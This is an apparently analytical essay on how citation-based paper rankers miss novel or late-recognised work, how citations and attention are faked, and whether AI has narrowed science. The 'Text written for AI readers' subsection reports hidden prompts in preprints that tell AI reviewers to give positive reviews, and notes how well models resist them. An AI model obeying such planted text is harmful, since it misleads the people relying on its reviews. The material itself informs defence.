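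## Whether citation counts miss important ideas

Leaving uncited papers out of a ranking does more harm when citations are a poor measure of importance. Most papers that become influential get some citations within a few years. But early counts are less reliable than later ones, and they tend to understate the importance of papers that combine ideas in new ways.

### What a count measures, and when

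A paper's citation total measures its influence on later writing, not whether it is correct. Most research on citations accepts this limit. *Revisiting the scientometric conceptualization of impact and its measurement* (2018), for example, uses late citation counts as the benchmark for judging early ones. This is practical, but it misses important ideas that nobody ever picked up, as does nearly all research on neglected papers.

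The citation window is the period over which someone counts citations. A longer window is more accurate but delays the answer. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) concludes that the choice of window usually makes little difference. *Predicting long-term publication impact through a combination of early citations* (2019) finds that three years are enough, on average, to predict long-term impact with acceptable accuracy.

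That second study was written with national research assessments in mind. According to the study, a short window will omit some papers that do well later, but there is no reason for this to happen more at one university than at another. The errors would then roughly cancel out when comparing universities, but not in a reading list, especially if they fall mostly on one kind of research. The study also finds that predictions are less accurate for papers with few early citations, which are the ones a citation ranker would hide.

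A three-year citation window may also be too short for some fields. *Assessing the varying level of impact measurement accuracy* (2018) recommends a longer one for mathematics. *Predicting the long-term citation impact of recent publications* (2015) describes earlier work in which a journal's impact factor (the average number of citations to its recent articles) predicted a paper's long-term citations better than the paper's early citations did, particularly in mathematics and computer science. Alignment draws on both fields, so early counts may be a poor guide to its more mathematical work.

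### Sleeping beauties

Scientists sometimes defend an uncited paper by saying it is ahead of its time. To find out how often this is true, van Raan (2004, *Sleeping Beauties in science*) searched about 20 million articles for papers that went almost unnoticed for years and then suddenly attracted attention. He called them sleeping beauties, and described each by how long it went almost unnoticed and how many citations it got during that period and in the four years after it.

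Sleeping beauties, papers that receive few citations for years and then many, turned out to be rare. Of about a million papers from 1988, only 48 had at most ten citations in their first ten years and then more than 20 in the next four. The number depends heavily on the definition, especially on how many citations count as waking up. By van Raan's formula, doubling the required length of sleep cuts the number of sleeping beauties by a factor of about 6.5, while doubling the required number of citations after waking cuts it by a factor of nearly 100.

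Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided such thresholds with a score they call the beauty coefficient. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year. For each year up to the peak, they take the gap between the line and the actual count, and divide it by the actual count, or by 1 if the count is zero. The coefficient B is the sum:

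B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t)

Here c_t is the number of citations in year t and ℓ_t is the height of the line in that year. Suppose a paper gets nothing for four years and then ten citations:

| Years since publication | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Height of the line | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Gap | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 0 |

Its coefficient is 2.5 + 5 + 7.5 = 15. A paper whose citations grew along the line would score 0. Because of the division, even a few early citations lower the score a lot. The paper that scored 15 would score only 4.5 if it had received two citations in each of the three middle years.

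Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22 million papers and found no natural dividing line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Scores ran continuously from below zero to 11,600, the score of a 1906 chemistry paper on adsorption whose citations took off in 2002. They concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional.

This result is compatible with van Raan's because mild delays in recognition are common, while long neglect followed by great success is rare. The top 1% of papers by beauty coefficient starts at a score of about 33, which a paper can reach by getting no citations for twelve years and then six in one year. Such a paper was recognized late, but that is hardly a sign of a major discovery.

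Physics, chemistry and mathematics had especially many of the highest-scoring papers, and statistics and medicine also did well. Even famous authors' work could be neglected for decades. The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete is in the top 15, with an awakening date of 1994. The ranking favours old papers, though, because recent ones haven't existed long enough to be neglected for that long.

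### What wakes a neglected paper

When a long-ignored paper starts to be cited, the new readers often come from another discipline. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores for delayed recognition, about 80% got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own field. One example from the social sciences is Zachary's 1977 study of how a small group split in two. It went nearly unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists began using its data as a standard test for methods of finding communities in networks. Those citations show that the data were useful, but they are much weaker evidence that Zachary's original argument was important.

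A new discovery can also revive old theory. Physics Today's *kissed by a prince* describes five papers from 1951 to 1960 about how electrons hop between ions in magnetic crystals. The papers came back into use in 1994, after a team at Siemens found a large magnetic effect in the same kind of crystal. Practical use can revive papers too. *Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents* (van Raan, 2016) reports that roughly half of sleeping beauties are application-oriented. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, a mention in a patent woke 16% of those in physics. *Paper-Patent Citation Linkages as Early Signs for Predicting Delayed Recognized Knowledge* (2019) suggests that reviews, guidelines and books may wake such papers in clinical medicine.

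Sometimes a neglected paper starts being cited because one person happens to remember it. The most extreme case in van Raan's first study was Larry Romans's 1986 paper on supergravity, which had no citations for ten years. In 1995 Joseph Polchinski rediscovered the phenomenon it described. A colleague then recalled Romans's paper, probably because all three had links to the same institute in Santa Barbara. Polchinski cited it, and it received 64 citations over the next four years.

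An AI research assistant that searches by meaning could make this kind of connection without relying on anyone's memory. But Romans's paper had no citations when Polchinski needed it, so an assistant that weighted citations heavily could have left it out of the answer.

### Novel papers take longer

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) found in *Bias against Novelty in Science* that novel papers are neglected more than others. This matters because random neglect would slow a field down without changing its direction. They examined the journals cited by each of 661,643 papers from 2001, and counted a paper as novel if it cited two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together.

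Wang and colleagues gave more weight to new pairs of journals from distant parts of science. Each new pair added 1 minus the similarity of the two journals to a paper's novelty score. Two journals are similar if other papers tend to cite them alongside the same third journals. For example, a 2001 paper showed how valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, affects the control of genes. Its references covered 42 journals, which make 861 pairs, and nine of those were new. That put it in the top 1% of its field, which they call highly novel.

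Highly novel papers had more variable citation counts over 15 years than papers that made no new pairs. Their odds of being in the most cited tenth of their field, rather than the middle, were 18% higher, but their odds of being in the least cited tenth were also 15% higher. Their odds of reaching the top 1% were 57% higher.

Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be in the top 1% by citations when citations were counted over less than three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show a clear advantage. Highly novel papers eventually succeeded because of citations from other fields. In their home field, they were at a disadvantage for seven years and never gained a significant lead.

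A developer who replaced citation counts with venue prestige or reviewers' scores might keep the same bias against highly novel work. Highly novel papers appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of comparable papers. Wang and colleagues also cite a field experiment at a medical school in which expert evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals.

The measure relies partly on hindsight, because it counted a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. Excluding the other new pairs could make novelty look more successful than it is, although the study did test how much the results depended on this rule. A reference list is also only a rough guide to novelty, since an alignment paper with a strange new idea might cite the same sources as everyone else.

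A different measure gives a similar result. In *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025) built networks of scientific concepts, linking two concepts when a paper first combined them. Sometimes a new link closes a ring of concepts, leaving a gap in the middle. They call a paper that does this a gap opener, and only 0.84% of papers qualify.

Gap openers received 6.1% fewer citations than conventional papers in their first five years but 31.4% more over twenty years, moving ahead after about eight years. The long-run advantage in top-cited papers also appeared in five other databases, so it probably doesn't depend on one classification system.

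The early deficit is small, however. In a scoring formula that uses the logarithm of citations, 6% fewer citations would hardly change a paper's rank. Papers also differ widely from the average. The paper that introduced optical coherence tomography, an eye-imaging method, appeared in *Science* in 1991, but the method took more than a decade to become standard. Another gap opener, on computing with DNA, had 253 citations within five years. Because novel work can be popular immediately, the danger is mainly to novel papers that take longer to attract citations.

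### Why early citations still deserve some trust

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, studied delayed recognition for more than two decades and became sceptical of it. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) reported that only 60 of 450,000 papers from 1980, or 1.3 in 10,000, had few citations at first and many later. They concluded that "nearly all significant research" is well cited within three to five years. Their article gives the period of early neglect as five years, but in the original study, *Better late than never?* by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, the 60 papers had at most one citation in their first three years. With a limit of two citations in five years, only 16 papers qualified.

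Most neglected papers stay neglected. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming a sleeping beauty. The researcher who coined the term told Pesquisa FAPESP that the great majority of unnoticed articles will remain so "simply because they are not interesting".

Famous cases of neglect are picked with hindsight and may not be accurate. The usual example is Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, but Garfield disputed the claim that scientists had ignored it (Mir and Ausloos, 2025, *Forsaking your own*). Mir and Ausloos found a better-documented case in Garfield's own 1980 article on delayed recognition. Excluding self-citations, it received ten citations in 25 years. Citations picked up in 2007, but it gained only 20 over four years, so a reader who missed it wouldn't have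 missed much that the field was using.

An awakening may be due to luck rather than people having overlooked a paper's merits. *Are “Sleeping Beauties” to be expected?* points out that if citations arrive at random, some papers will still have a long quiet spell followed by a burst. This could explain many mild cases, but it is less convincing for extreme ones. When Ke and colleagues randomly reshuffled the citations between physics papers, without letting any paper cite a later one, no paper scored above 30, whereas one paper scored 1,722 in the real data.

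The sceptics' evidence also has a flaw, because early citations predict later ones partly by causing them, as the mailing-list experiments suggest. In all of these studies, a good paper that went unnoticed because of an unlucky start would look the same as one that deserved to be ignored. Early citations are therefore a better predictor of later citations than of merit, and widespread use of citation ranking could make them predict later citations even better without making them any more informative about merit.

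### How much would a ranker miss?

The relevant measure is the share of eventually successful papers that were sleeping beauties. The figure of 1.3 in 10,000 is their share of all papers, most of which never become important, so it doesn't show how often citation counts miss important ideas.

Data in Glänzel and colleagues suggest that, very roughly, only 0.4% of the 1980 papers with more than 15 citations by 2000 had none by the end of 1984. About 31% of all the 1980 papers were uncited at the end of 1984, and 0.3% of those went on to get more than 15 citations by 2000. They made up about 0.09% of all the papers, compared with the 25% that got more than 15 citations overall.

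This is a low estimate, because a ranker also hides papers with two or three citations if their rivals have fifty. Other definitions give higher figures. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) classified 166,870 papers by the shape of their citation curves and found 5,718 typical cases of instant recognition and 126 of delayed recognition, so delayed papers were about 2% of the two groups together. In *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report significant delays for 33% of highly cited physics papers. They write "most" in their conclusion, which their figure doesn't support. They use the beauty coefficient, which can count a paper as delayed even if it had enough early citations to rank reasonably well.

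For papers at least five years old, I would guess that a ranker with a moderate citation weight misses a few percent of those that later prove influential. The loss must be larger for papers less than three years old, because most of them have few citations whatever their quality. Nobody seems to have measured these losses by running a real ranker on an old snapshot of the literature and checking which papers below the cutoff later became influential.

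Highly novel papers also make up only a small share of successful research. They are 1% of all papers in Wang and colleagues' data, and because their odds of being among the most cited 1% are 57% higher, they make up roughly 1.6% of that group. A ranker that hid all of them would still show about 98% of the eventual hits. But the missing hits would be unusually likely to come from outside the prevailing approach, and losing those does the most harm to a field that is unsure of its approach. Many alignment papers are also less than eight years old, the age at which gap openers move ahead, so ideas that will be recognised late may still look like failures.

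### Does momentum find them sooner?

Momentum can't improve a paper's ranking until its citations start to rise. In the example with yearly citations of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, momentum is zero until the last year.

After the awakening, momentum responds much faster than total citations. Suppose a paper has 10 citations after 20 years and then starts to gain 20 a year, while a rival of the same age has 1,000 and also gains 20 a year. The two have equal momentum within a year, but ten years after the awakening their totals are still 210 and 1,200. Citations divided by age, the ratio that Semantic Scholar uses, also responds slowly. A year after the awakening, it is about 1.4 for the first paper and 49 for the second.

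Most of the 1988 sleeping beauties that van Raan found gained only about six or seven citations a year after waking, so a ranker that uses recent citations would still put them well below a fashionable paper that gains 100. It might be better to compare a paper's citations with its own past, since a rise from zero to six is more surprising than a rise from 94 to 100. That signal would be noisy, though, because a single research group could produce six citations.

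Momentum would count against novel papers that gain citations slowly, but are not ignored, in their first two or three years. But if gap openers overtake conventional papers in total citations after eight years, their yearly citations must have moved ahead earlier, so momentum should start to favour them sooner than total citations do.

### Predicting importance without citations

A ranker could try to judge a new paper from information other than citations. *From Node2Vec to GPT-based GraphRAG* (2026) describes this as a cold-start problem, since there is almost no direct evidence of how people will cite the paper. But the paper's text is somewhat informative. *MIRAI* (2026) cites a study in which a model given only the text of computational linguistics papers predicted their citation ranking with a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would be perfect.

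Most such systems, though, predict early success rather than find papers that early citations miss. *LLM4Impact* (2026) uses a language model to forecast citations for each of the first five years. In one test, its error on a logarithmic scale rose from 0.68 in the first year to 0.92 in the fifth. Five years is also too short to see gap openers overtake other papers.

*KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) relies on authors' track records. In a test on 10,386 new papers, those whose authors it could reliably identify were twice as likely to reach the top tenth of early citations. Relying on track records may be useful for following a fast-moving field, but it could work against new directions. Kedrick and colleagues found that gap openers tend to come from small teams early in their careers, whose track records are short.

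Language models might do better if developers asked them about something other than citations. *Can Large Language Models Estimate the Likely Technological Impact of Scientific Research?* (2026) had three models rate 107,615 biotechnology papers from 1980 to 2015 and compared the ratings with how often patents cited each paper. The models found high-impact papers more often than random selection would, though that is a weak baseline. The papers were also at least a decade old, so the models may have learned from their training data which ones mattered.

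*Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) tested more directly whether a model can find good papers that experts overlooked. Its test set included highly cited papers that human reviewers had missed and weaker papers they had rated highly. For papers in the top 1% by citations, two models reached F1 scores of about 0.52 to 0.53. F1 combines the share of these papers a model finds with the share of its picks that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. At that level, a developer could use the model to suggest extra papers for a person to check, but shouldn't let it filter papers out.

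A ranker can also get more out of existing citations. Collison, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Crystal*, had language models read a paper and rank its references by how much each one mattered to it. They repeated this three times with the list in random order, because models tend to be influenced by position, and took a majority vote. The result agreed with human labels 9.5 percentage points more often than the previous best method did. It also closely matched a language-processing association's test-of-time awards.

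Weighting citations this way could help an alignment paper that three research projects had built on, relative to one that three hundred papers mention in passing. But it wouldn't help a paper like Romans's, which nobody had cited.

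## Whether citations and attention can be manufactured

A ranker that weighs citations relies on them being genuine. People can buy citations cheaply, and Google Scholar has counted many that were obviously fake. But honest researchers who choose topics that rank well may have a larger effect than fake citations on which ideas the field pursues.

Goodhart's law is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A citation count is informative as long as people cite papers for reasons other than raising the count. Once a ranker favors papers with higher counts, authors gain from anything that raises theirs, whether or not it improves the paper.

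In the first section's worked example, the well-cited paper A beat the barely cited paper B by 0.75 to 0.66 when recent citations were also counted. A hundred fake citations within a year would raise B's score to 0.78, enough to overtake A, but the same number would add only about 0.01 to A's score. Because the formula uses a logarithm, fake citations help most when a paper has few real ones.

### Long-run changes in publishing

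In *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, Fire and Guestrin (2018) looked for signs of Goodhart's law in a database of more than 120 million papers. The share of papers that cited their own authors' earlier work rose from 3.67% in 1950 to 8.29% in 2014, and the highest number of self-citations in a single paper rose from 10 to over 250. Researchers who started in 2000 published an average of 4.05 papers in their first ten years, compared with 1.55 for those who started in 1950. Papers became shorter while their reference lists grew, and longer reference lists raise citation counts overall.

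Fire and Guestrin conclude that the metrics have become targets. The trends fit that explanation, but they also fit others. Someone who has written more papers has more of their own work to build on, and a larger literature gives everyone more to cite. The data can't separate these causes from deliberate attempts to raise the numbers.

### Fake and purchased citations

The clearest evidence of manipulation comes from *The Google Scholar Experiment* (Delgado López-Cózar, Robinson-García and Torres-Salinas, 2013). In 2012, the researchers put six fake documents by an invented author on a university website. Each document cited the same 129 papers by members of their own research group, for a total of 774 citations. Google Scholar indexed the documents within a month. One researcher's citation count rose from 4 to 29 and another's from 227 to 416.

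Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Google Scholar is manipulatable*, used the same idea with a language model. They generated 20 papers under a fictional author's name, which cited only one another and some papers that didn't exist. Google Scholar credited the author with 380 citations and listed them as the 36th most cited scientist on the subject of fake news. The team then bought 50 more citations from a company. These came from five papers, four of them in the same special issue of a journal that mainly publishes chemistry.

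Citations can be bought cheaply. *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation* (Richardson, 2025) describes an advertisement offering 100 citations for $300. The advertisement linked to the profile of an apparent client whose yearly citations had risen from 135 to 1,223. Some of those citations came from two fake journals, whose articles Google's AI-written search summaries were also citing. An AI system can therefore pass fake work on to readers even if it doesn't use citation counts.

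Citation sellers also work in bulk. In *Citation Farming on ResearchGate*, Erdoğan, Daniel and colleagues (2026) collected 2,988 papers from five suspicious accounts on a site where researchers share their work. They found 240 groups of papers with identical reference lists. One author got 224 of their 436 citations from such groups. About 1,000 of the papers seemed intended to boost citations, and the rest seemed intended to make the accounts look credible.

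Paper mills, which sell fabricated papers, also form citation rings. *Scientific fraud and dubious publication practices* describes an analysis of 416 retracted papers, more than 90% of them from three mills that cited one another heavily. Papers from mills also appear in conference proceedings. Pirelli (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, matched titles offered for sale on social media to 2,062 papers from 366 engineering and computing conferences. At the worst of these conferences, the matched papers made up nearly a quarter of the total.

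It is much harder to say how common manipulation is across science. Erdoğan and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 16% of more than 20,000 biomedical authors may have manipulated reference lists to some degree. The estimate is based on unusual citation patterns, some of which may be innocent.

A researcher cited by fake papers may not have arranged the citations. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes 15 plagiarised preprints that all cited the same computer science paper. The researcher they cited denied any involvement and had asked for the preprints to be removed. One of the people who uncovered the network pointed out that somebody could use fake citations to discredit a colleague. A ranker that automatically penalised papers with suspicious citations would make such an attack more effective.

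### References that language models invent

Language models also produce false citations that nobody paid for. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Because typing errors and database gaps mean that some references can never be matched to a real publication, they measured how far the unmatched share had risen above its level before ChatGPT. They estimated that papers in four large collections would contain 146,932 invented references in 2025. By August of that year, the rate on arXiv was 0.39% of references.

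An invented reference names a paper that doesn't exist, so it can't raise a real paper's citation count, but it can add to an author's total if a database credits them with the invented paper. Zhao and colleagues found that real scientists named in invented references had 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. They also found that the valid references in the same papers leaned towards prominent authors. This second pattern matters more for ranking because valid references count as citations and far outnumber invented ones.

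Studies differ on whether fabricated references are spread across many papers or concentrated in a few. Zhao and colleagues found mainly a rise in papers with a small share of unmatched references. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) found 13 fabricated references in 50 surveys of AI research, 11 of them in just two papers. Thirteen references are too few to settle the question, and surveys may differ from other papers. A developer could remove most fabricated references by excluding the worst papers if the problem is concentrated, but would have to check every reference if it is widespread.

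### Text written for AI readers

In July 2025, journalists reported that some preprints contained instructions to AI reviewers in white or microscopic text, which people can't see but a language model can read. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers on arXiv and none on four other preprint servers. Most of the hidden texts asked for a positive review or a recommendation to accept the paper. The true number is probably higher, because authors can remove the text before making a paper public.

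Lin cites an experiment in which hidden text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own test, however, it made no difference when the user had explicitly asked for criticism. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some models remain highly vulnerable while others are much more resistant. Hidden text could in principle also affect an AI research assistant, which likewise reads text that its users never see, but nobody seems to have documented a case.

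One of the 18 papers Lin lists, the first version of *Alignment Quality Index (AQI)* by Borah, Sharma and colleagues (2025), is about alignment. It proposes a way to measure how clearly a model's internal activity separates safe from unsafe requests. Another, *Understanding Language Model Circuits through Knowledge Editing* (2024), is about interpretability, a neighbouring field. Lin doesn't show who added the text or whether it influenced any review, but thinks motives across the 18 papers ranged from naive copying to calculated manipulation. I know of no documented citation rings or purchased citations in alignment research, though nobody seems to have searched for them systematically.

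Authors can also try to attract an AI system's attention with text that everyone can see. Jinadu and colleagues summarise two studies of this that seem to disagree. Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) added material such as statistics, quotations and citations to web sources, which increased the sources' visibility in AI-written answers by up to 40%. Puerto and colleagues (2025) found that such methods were largely ineffective compared with ordinary search engine optimisation, and that the gains became zero-sum as more people used the methods.

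Competition explains part of the difference. Suppose ten equally good sources each get 10% of an answer, and one author rewrites a source, raising its share to 14%. The table shows what happens if others copy the method, assuming it makes every rewritten source equally attractive.

| Sources rewritten | Share of each rewritten source | Share of each other source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 10% |
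| 1 | 14% | 9.6% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 8.1% |
| 10 | 10% | – |

The first author to use the method gains 40%, but the gain halves once five authors use it and disappears once all ten do. Until then, authors who don't use it lose attention.

Competition can't explain why the methods did poorly against ordinary search engine optimisation. The two studies used different tasks, and the 40% gain in the first study was its best result, which is weak evidence of the typical gain. Ordinary optimisation may also help earlier, by getting a page retrieved. The second study covered question answering and product recommendations, so it is uncertain how well either result applies to scientific papers.

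*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that rewriting papers without changing their science raised AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. Few people would call such rewriting fraud, and a clearer abstract helps human readers too. But if a language model's relevance scores respond to style in the same way, a polished paper could outrank a better one.

### How well defences work

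Much of the clean-up has happened only after someone complained. Google deleted the fake author invented for the 2012 experiment two days after Delgado López-Cózar and colleagues published their results, but an earlier test document stayed in the index for weeks. In 2025, Richardson reported that Google still hadn't removed purchased citations exposed a year before. The two fake journals had reached Google Scholar through PhilPapers, a philosophy index, which removed all their articles within a week of Richardson's post.

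Screening papers before they appear helps, but it lets most invented references through. Zhao and colleagues found that manuscripts arXiv rejected had invented references at 4.5 times the rate of those it accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of invented references still got past the moderators. In a sample of biology preprints, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the versions that journals published.

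arXiv has since become stricter. From 1 October 2026 it has limited each author to two submissions a month, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026). A cap does little to stop people who invent new authors, though arXiv's account checks did keep out the fictional scientist in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

Restrictions can also affect some kinds of research more than others. arXiv had earlier stopped accepting unpublished review papers in computer science because so many were machine-written. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimates that there were almost six times as many machine-written papers of other kinds, which the ban doesn't cover. Yet the ban could halve submissions on computers and society, a category that presumably includes some work on AI governance.

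Databases could also look for unusual citation patterns. Ibrahim and colleagues propose a citation concentration index, or c²-index, which is the largest number n such that n papers each cite a scientist at least n times. Multiplying it by the share of the scientist's citations that come from those papers gives an adjusted index:

adjusted index = n × (citations from those n papers / all citations)

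Four scientists involved in public scandals all scored above 5, while no Nobel laureate scored above 2. But a modest purchase of citations would go undetected. If someone with 200 ordinary citations buys 50 more, ten from each of five papers, their c²-index is 5 and their adjusted index is 5 × 50/250 = 1. The index also measures authors, whereas a ranker scores papers. Fifty fake papers that each cited the same paper once would not raise the index.

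A simpler defence is to count only citations from selected journals and conferences. Ibrahim and colleagues compared five suspicious authors with similar ordinary ones. When the team switched from Google Scholar to Scopus, a more selective database, the suspicious authors lost 96% of their citations and the ordinary authors lost 43%. Losing that many ordinary citations would be a serious drawback in alignment, where much of the work appears as preprints or online essays.

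A ranker could instead ignore references that a paper lists but never mentions in its text. This rule would have removed between 69% and 100% of the references in each of the five papers that supplied the purchased citations, with little harm to honest authors. It probably wouldn't work for long once sellers knew about it, because they could easily have a language model write a sentence mentioning each reference.

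### Honest adaptation

Suppose a student wants to work on agent foundations but notices that assistants rarely show people papers on it, so the student writes about a popular post-training method instead. The paper is good and its citations are genuine, but the ranking has still led a researcher to switch approaches.

Honest adaptation to popularity rankings influences which ideas the field pursues more than fraud does. It always pushes research towards whatever already ranks well, and it can involve many more people because it breaks no rules. Someone who buys citations usually wants credit for work they have already done, and buyers could come from any approach, so fraud makes citation counts less reliable without necessarily favouring one kind of research.

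Small yearly losses also add up. If 200 researchers work on a neglected approach, and a tenth of those remaining leave each year for a better-ranked one and aren't replaced, 118 are left after five years. Those who stay have fewer colleagues to cite them, which lowers their papers' ranking further.

Researchers may not notice that they are adapting their work to attract citations. If they get project ideas from a model rewarded for predicted citations, like Scientific Thinker, its training has already steered those ideas toward higher predicted citations.

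There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. *Google Scholar – Platforming the scholarly economy* argues that citation counts control which research people see. It also mentions an older criticism that journal rankings steer researchers from local questions towards more universal ones. That is a plausible precedent, but hiring and funding created that incentive as well as search. A student who moves to post-training may likewise be thinking of jobs.

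None of the defences against fake citations would detect this, because every citation is real. A better test would be to wait until a large search tool changes how much weight it gives citations, then compare the change in its users' choice of topics with the change among researchers who use other tools. The company that runs the tool would have to share its usage data, and the effect could take years to appear in published papers.

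## Whether AI has narrowed or widened science so far

Nobody has shown that AI has narrowed science as a whole. Papers that use AI methods cover a slightly smaller range of topics than other papers, but researchers who write with language models cite slightly newer and less famous work. Most of this evidence compares people who use AI with people who don't, so we can't infer much from it about the effects of popularity-weighted ranking. A similar argument began when journals moved online, well before language models.

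### The dispute over online journals

Researchers who leaf through printed journals see many papers they weren't looking for. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, the sociologist Evans (2008) argued that online search removes these chance encounters and takes readers straight to the papers everyone else is citing. Evans combined citation records for 34 million articles with data on when journals' back issues went online. To control for lasting differences between fields, Evans compared each journal or subfield only with itself as more of its issues became available.

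Each extra year of free back issues was associated with a 14% drop in the number of distinct articles cited. According to the model, five more years of free and paid access would cut the number of articles that researchers cite from a typical journal from 600 to 200 a year. Fifteen more years would lower the average age of references from 5.6 years to less than 4.5. Citations also became more concentrated as journals went online through paid services, although free access slightly reduced concentration within a journal.

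Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, reported the opposite trend in citations to 27 million papers. In 1990, 24% of medical papers received 80% of the citations in medicine within two years of publication. By 2005, that share of citations was spread across 33% of papers. In the social sciences the figure rose from 19% to 28%, and in the natural sciences and engineering from 23% to 28%. Only the humanities showed no trend.

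Google Scholar's engineers also found citations spreading to older articles and less-cited journals. Verstak, Acharya and colleagues (2014), in *On the Shoulders of Giants*, calculated that 36% of citations in 2013 went to articles at least ten years old, up from about 28% in 1990. Acharya, Verstak and colleagues (2014), in *Rise of the Rest*, found that the share of citations going to journals outside the ten most cited in their category rose from 27% in 1995 to 47% in 2013. In computer science, it more than doubled, to 50%. The team partly credits search engines that rank by relevance, because earlier databases usually listed the newest papers first.

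Neither result rules out entrenchment. The number of articles published each year almost tripled between 1990 and 2013, so any ten journals would probably have lost some of their share even if nobody had changed how they searched. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so a search engine that favours highly cited work would send readers to more of them. The engineers didn't check whether people who used Google Scholar cited differently from people who didn't.

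### Why the measures disagree

Evans and Larivière's team were partly answering different questions. Evans also found that researchers cited more distinct articles every year, because the literature was growing, but claimed that the number would have grown faster if journals had remained print-only. Suppose researchers in a field cited 1,000 distinct articles one year and 1,500 a decade later, but would have cited 1,800 without online access. Citations would then have spread across more articles over the decade, even though online access had a narrowing effect.

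Larivière and colleagues conclude that Evans's effect is either marginal or an artefact, but an overall trend cannot show this, because their data, as they acknowledge, contain nothing about online availability. Evans's estimate also has a weakness, because it assumes that nothing else relevant changed in a journal or subfield as its archive went online.

*Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations* (Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière, 2023) shows that leaving out uncited papers can reverse the trend. In an invented example, five of a field's ten papers have four citations each and the other five have none. Later, the uncited papers get one citation each. The table gives the Gini coefficient, where 0 means equal shares.

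| | Uncited papers included | Uncited papers left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.5 | 0 |
| After | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Citations have clearly spread out, but an analyst who starts from reference lists would report that they had become more concentrated, because uncited papers never appear in those lists. The same thing happens in real data. Between 1980 and 2020, concentration fell by 5% to 8% with uncited papers included, but rose by 4% to 7% when Kozlowski and colleagues worked from reference lists, which left them out.

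This can't be the whole explanation, because Larivière and colleagues also found a decline with the index that Evans used, which ignores uncited papers. That index sums the squares of each paper's share of citations. If n papers have equal shares, it equals 1/n, so it tends to fall as a literature grows even when citation habits stay the same.

Including uncited papers seems better for measuring neglect, since going from no citations to one is a real change for a paper. But the decline in concentration happened mostly between 1990 and the late 2000s. Since then, concentration has levelled off or risen, depending on the method. The top 1% of papers received about 10% of citations throughout. Kozlowski and colleagues attribute much of the decline to Europe and Asia's growing role in reducing the number of uncited papers, so the decline may have more to do with who does science than with how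 they search the literature.

Narrower citing could also be an improvement. In *Are Online and Free Online Access Broadening or Narrowing Research*, Stevan Harnad, an advocate of free access to research, suggests that researchers once cited whatever their library could afford, and that with everything online they can pick the best. He accepts that some people also cite papers because others do. Citation counts can't separate these two causes, because both concentrate citations on fewer papers.

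The Scholarly Kitchen (2008), a publishing blog, attributed Evans's result to the tools that came with online access, such as links to related articles and sorting by relevance or times cited. If that is right, the result is early evidence about ranking. However, Evans knew only whether a journal was online, not how readers had found its papers.

### Papers that use AI methods

Evans also co-wrote the paper with the best-known recent evidence for narrowing, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a classifier to look for AI use in 41.3 million papers across six natural sciences and found it in 310,957, or 0.75%. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

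As a group, though, the AI papers covered less ground. Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, took random batches of papers, and measured how far the most distant paper in each batch lay from the centre:

knowledge extent = max ‖p_i − c‖

Here p_i is the embedding of paper i and c is the average embedding in the batch. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22% less often. Hao and colleagues call these groups "lonely crowds", because many people work around a popular topic without building on each other's results.

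Hao and colleagues compare AI papers with other papers, not science before and after AI. Adding a narrow set of AI papers to an otherwise unchanged literature wouldn't shrink the total range of topics. Papers that share a method also tend to share vocabulary, which could bring their embeddings closer together even if their scientific questions were just as varied. Hao and colleagues say they can't fully establish cause and effect.

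"AI use" in this study mostly means using AI research methods. The most common include support vector machines, principal component analysis and convolutional neural networks, which find patterns in data. A geologist who classifies satellite images with a neural network counts as an AI user, but one who finds all their reading through an AI research assistant doesn't, unless their paper's title or abstract mentions AI.

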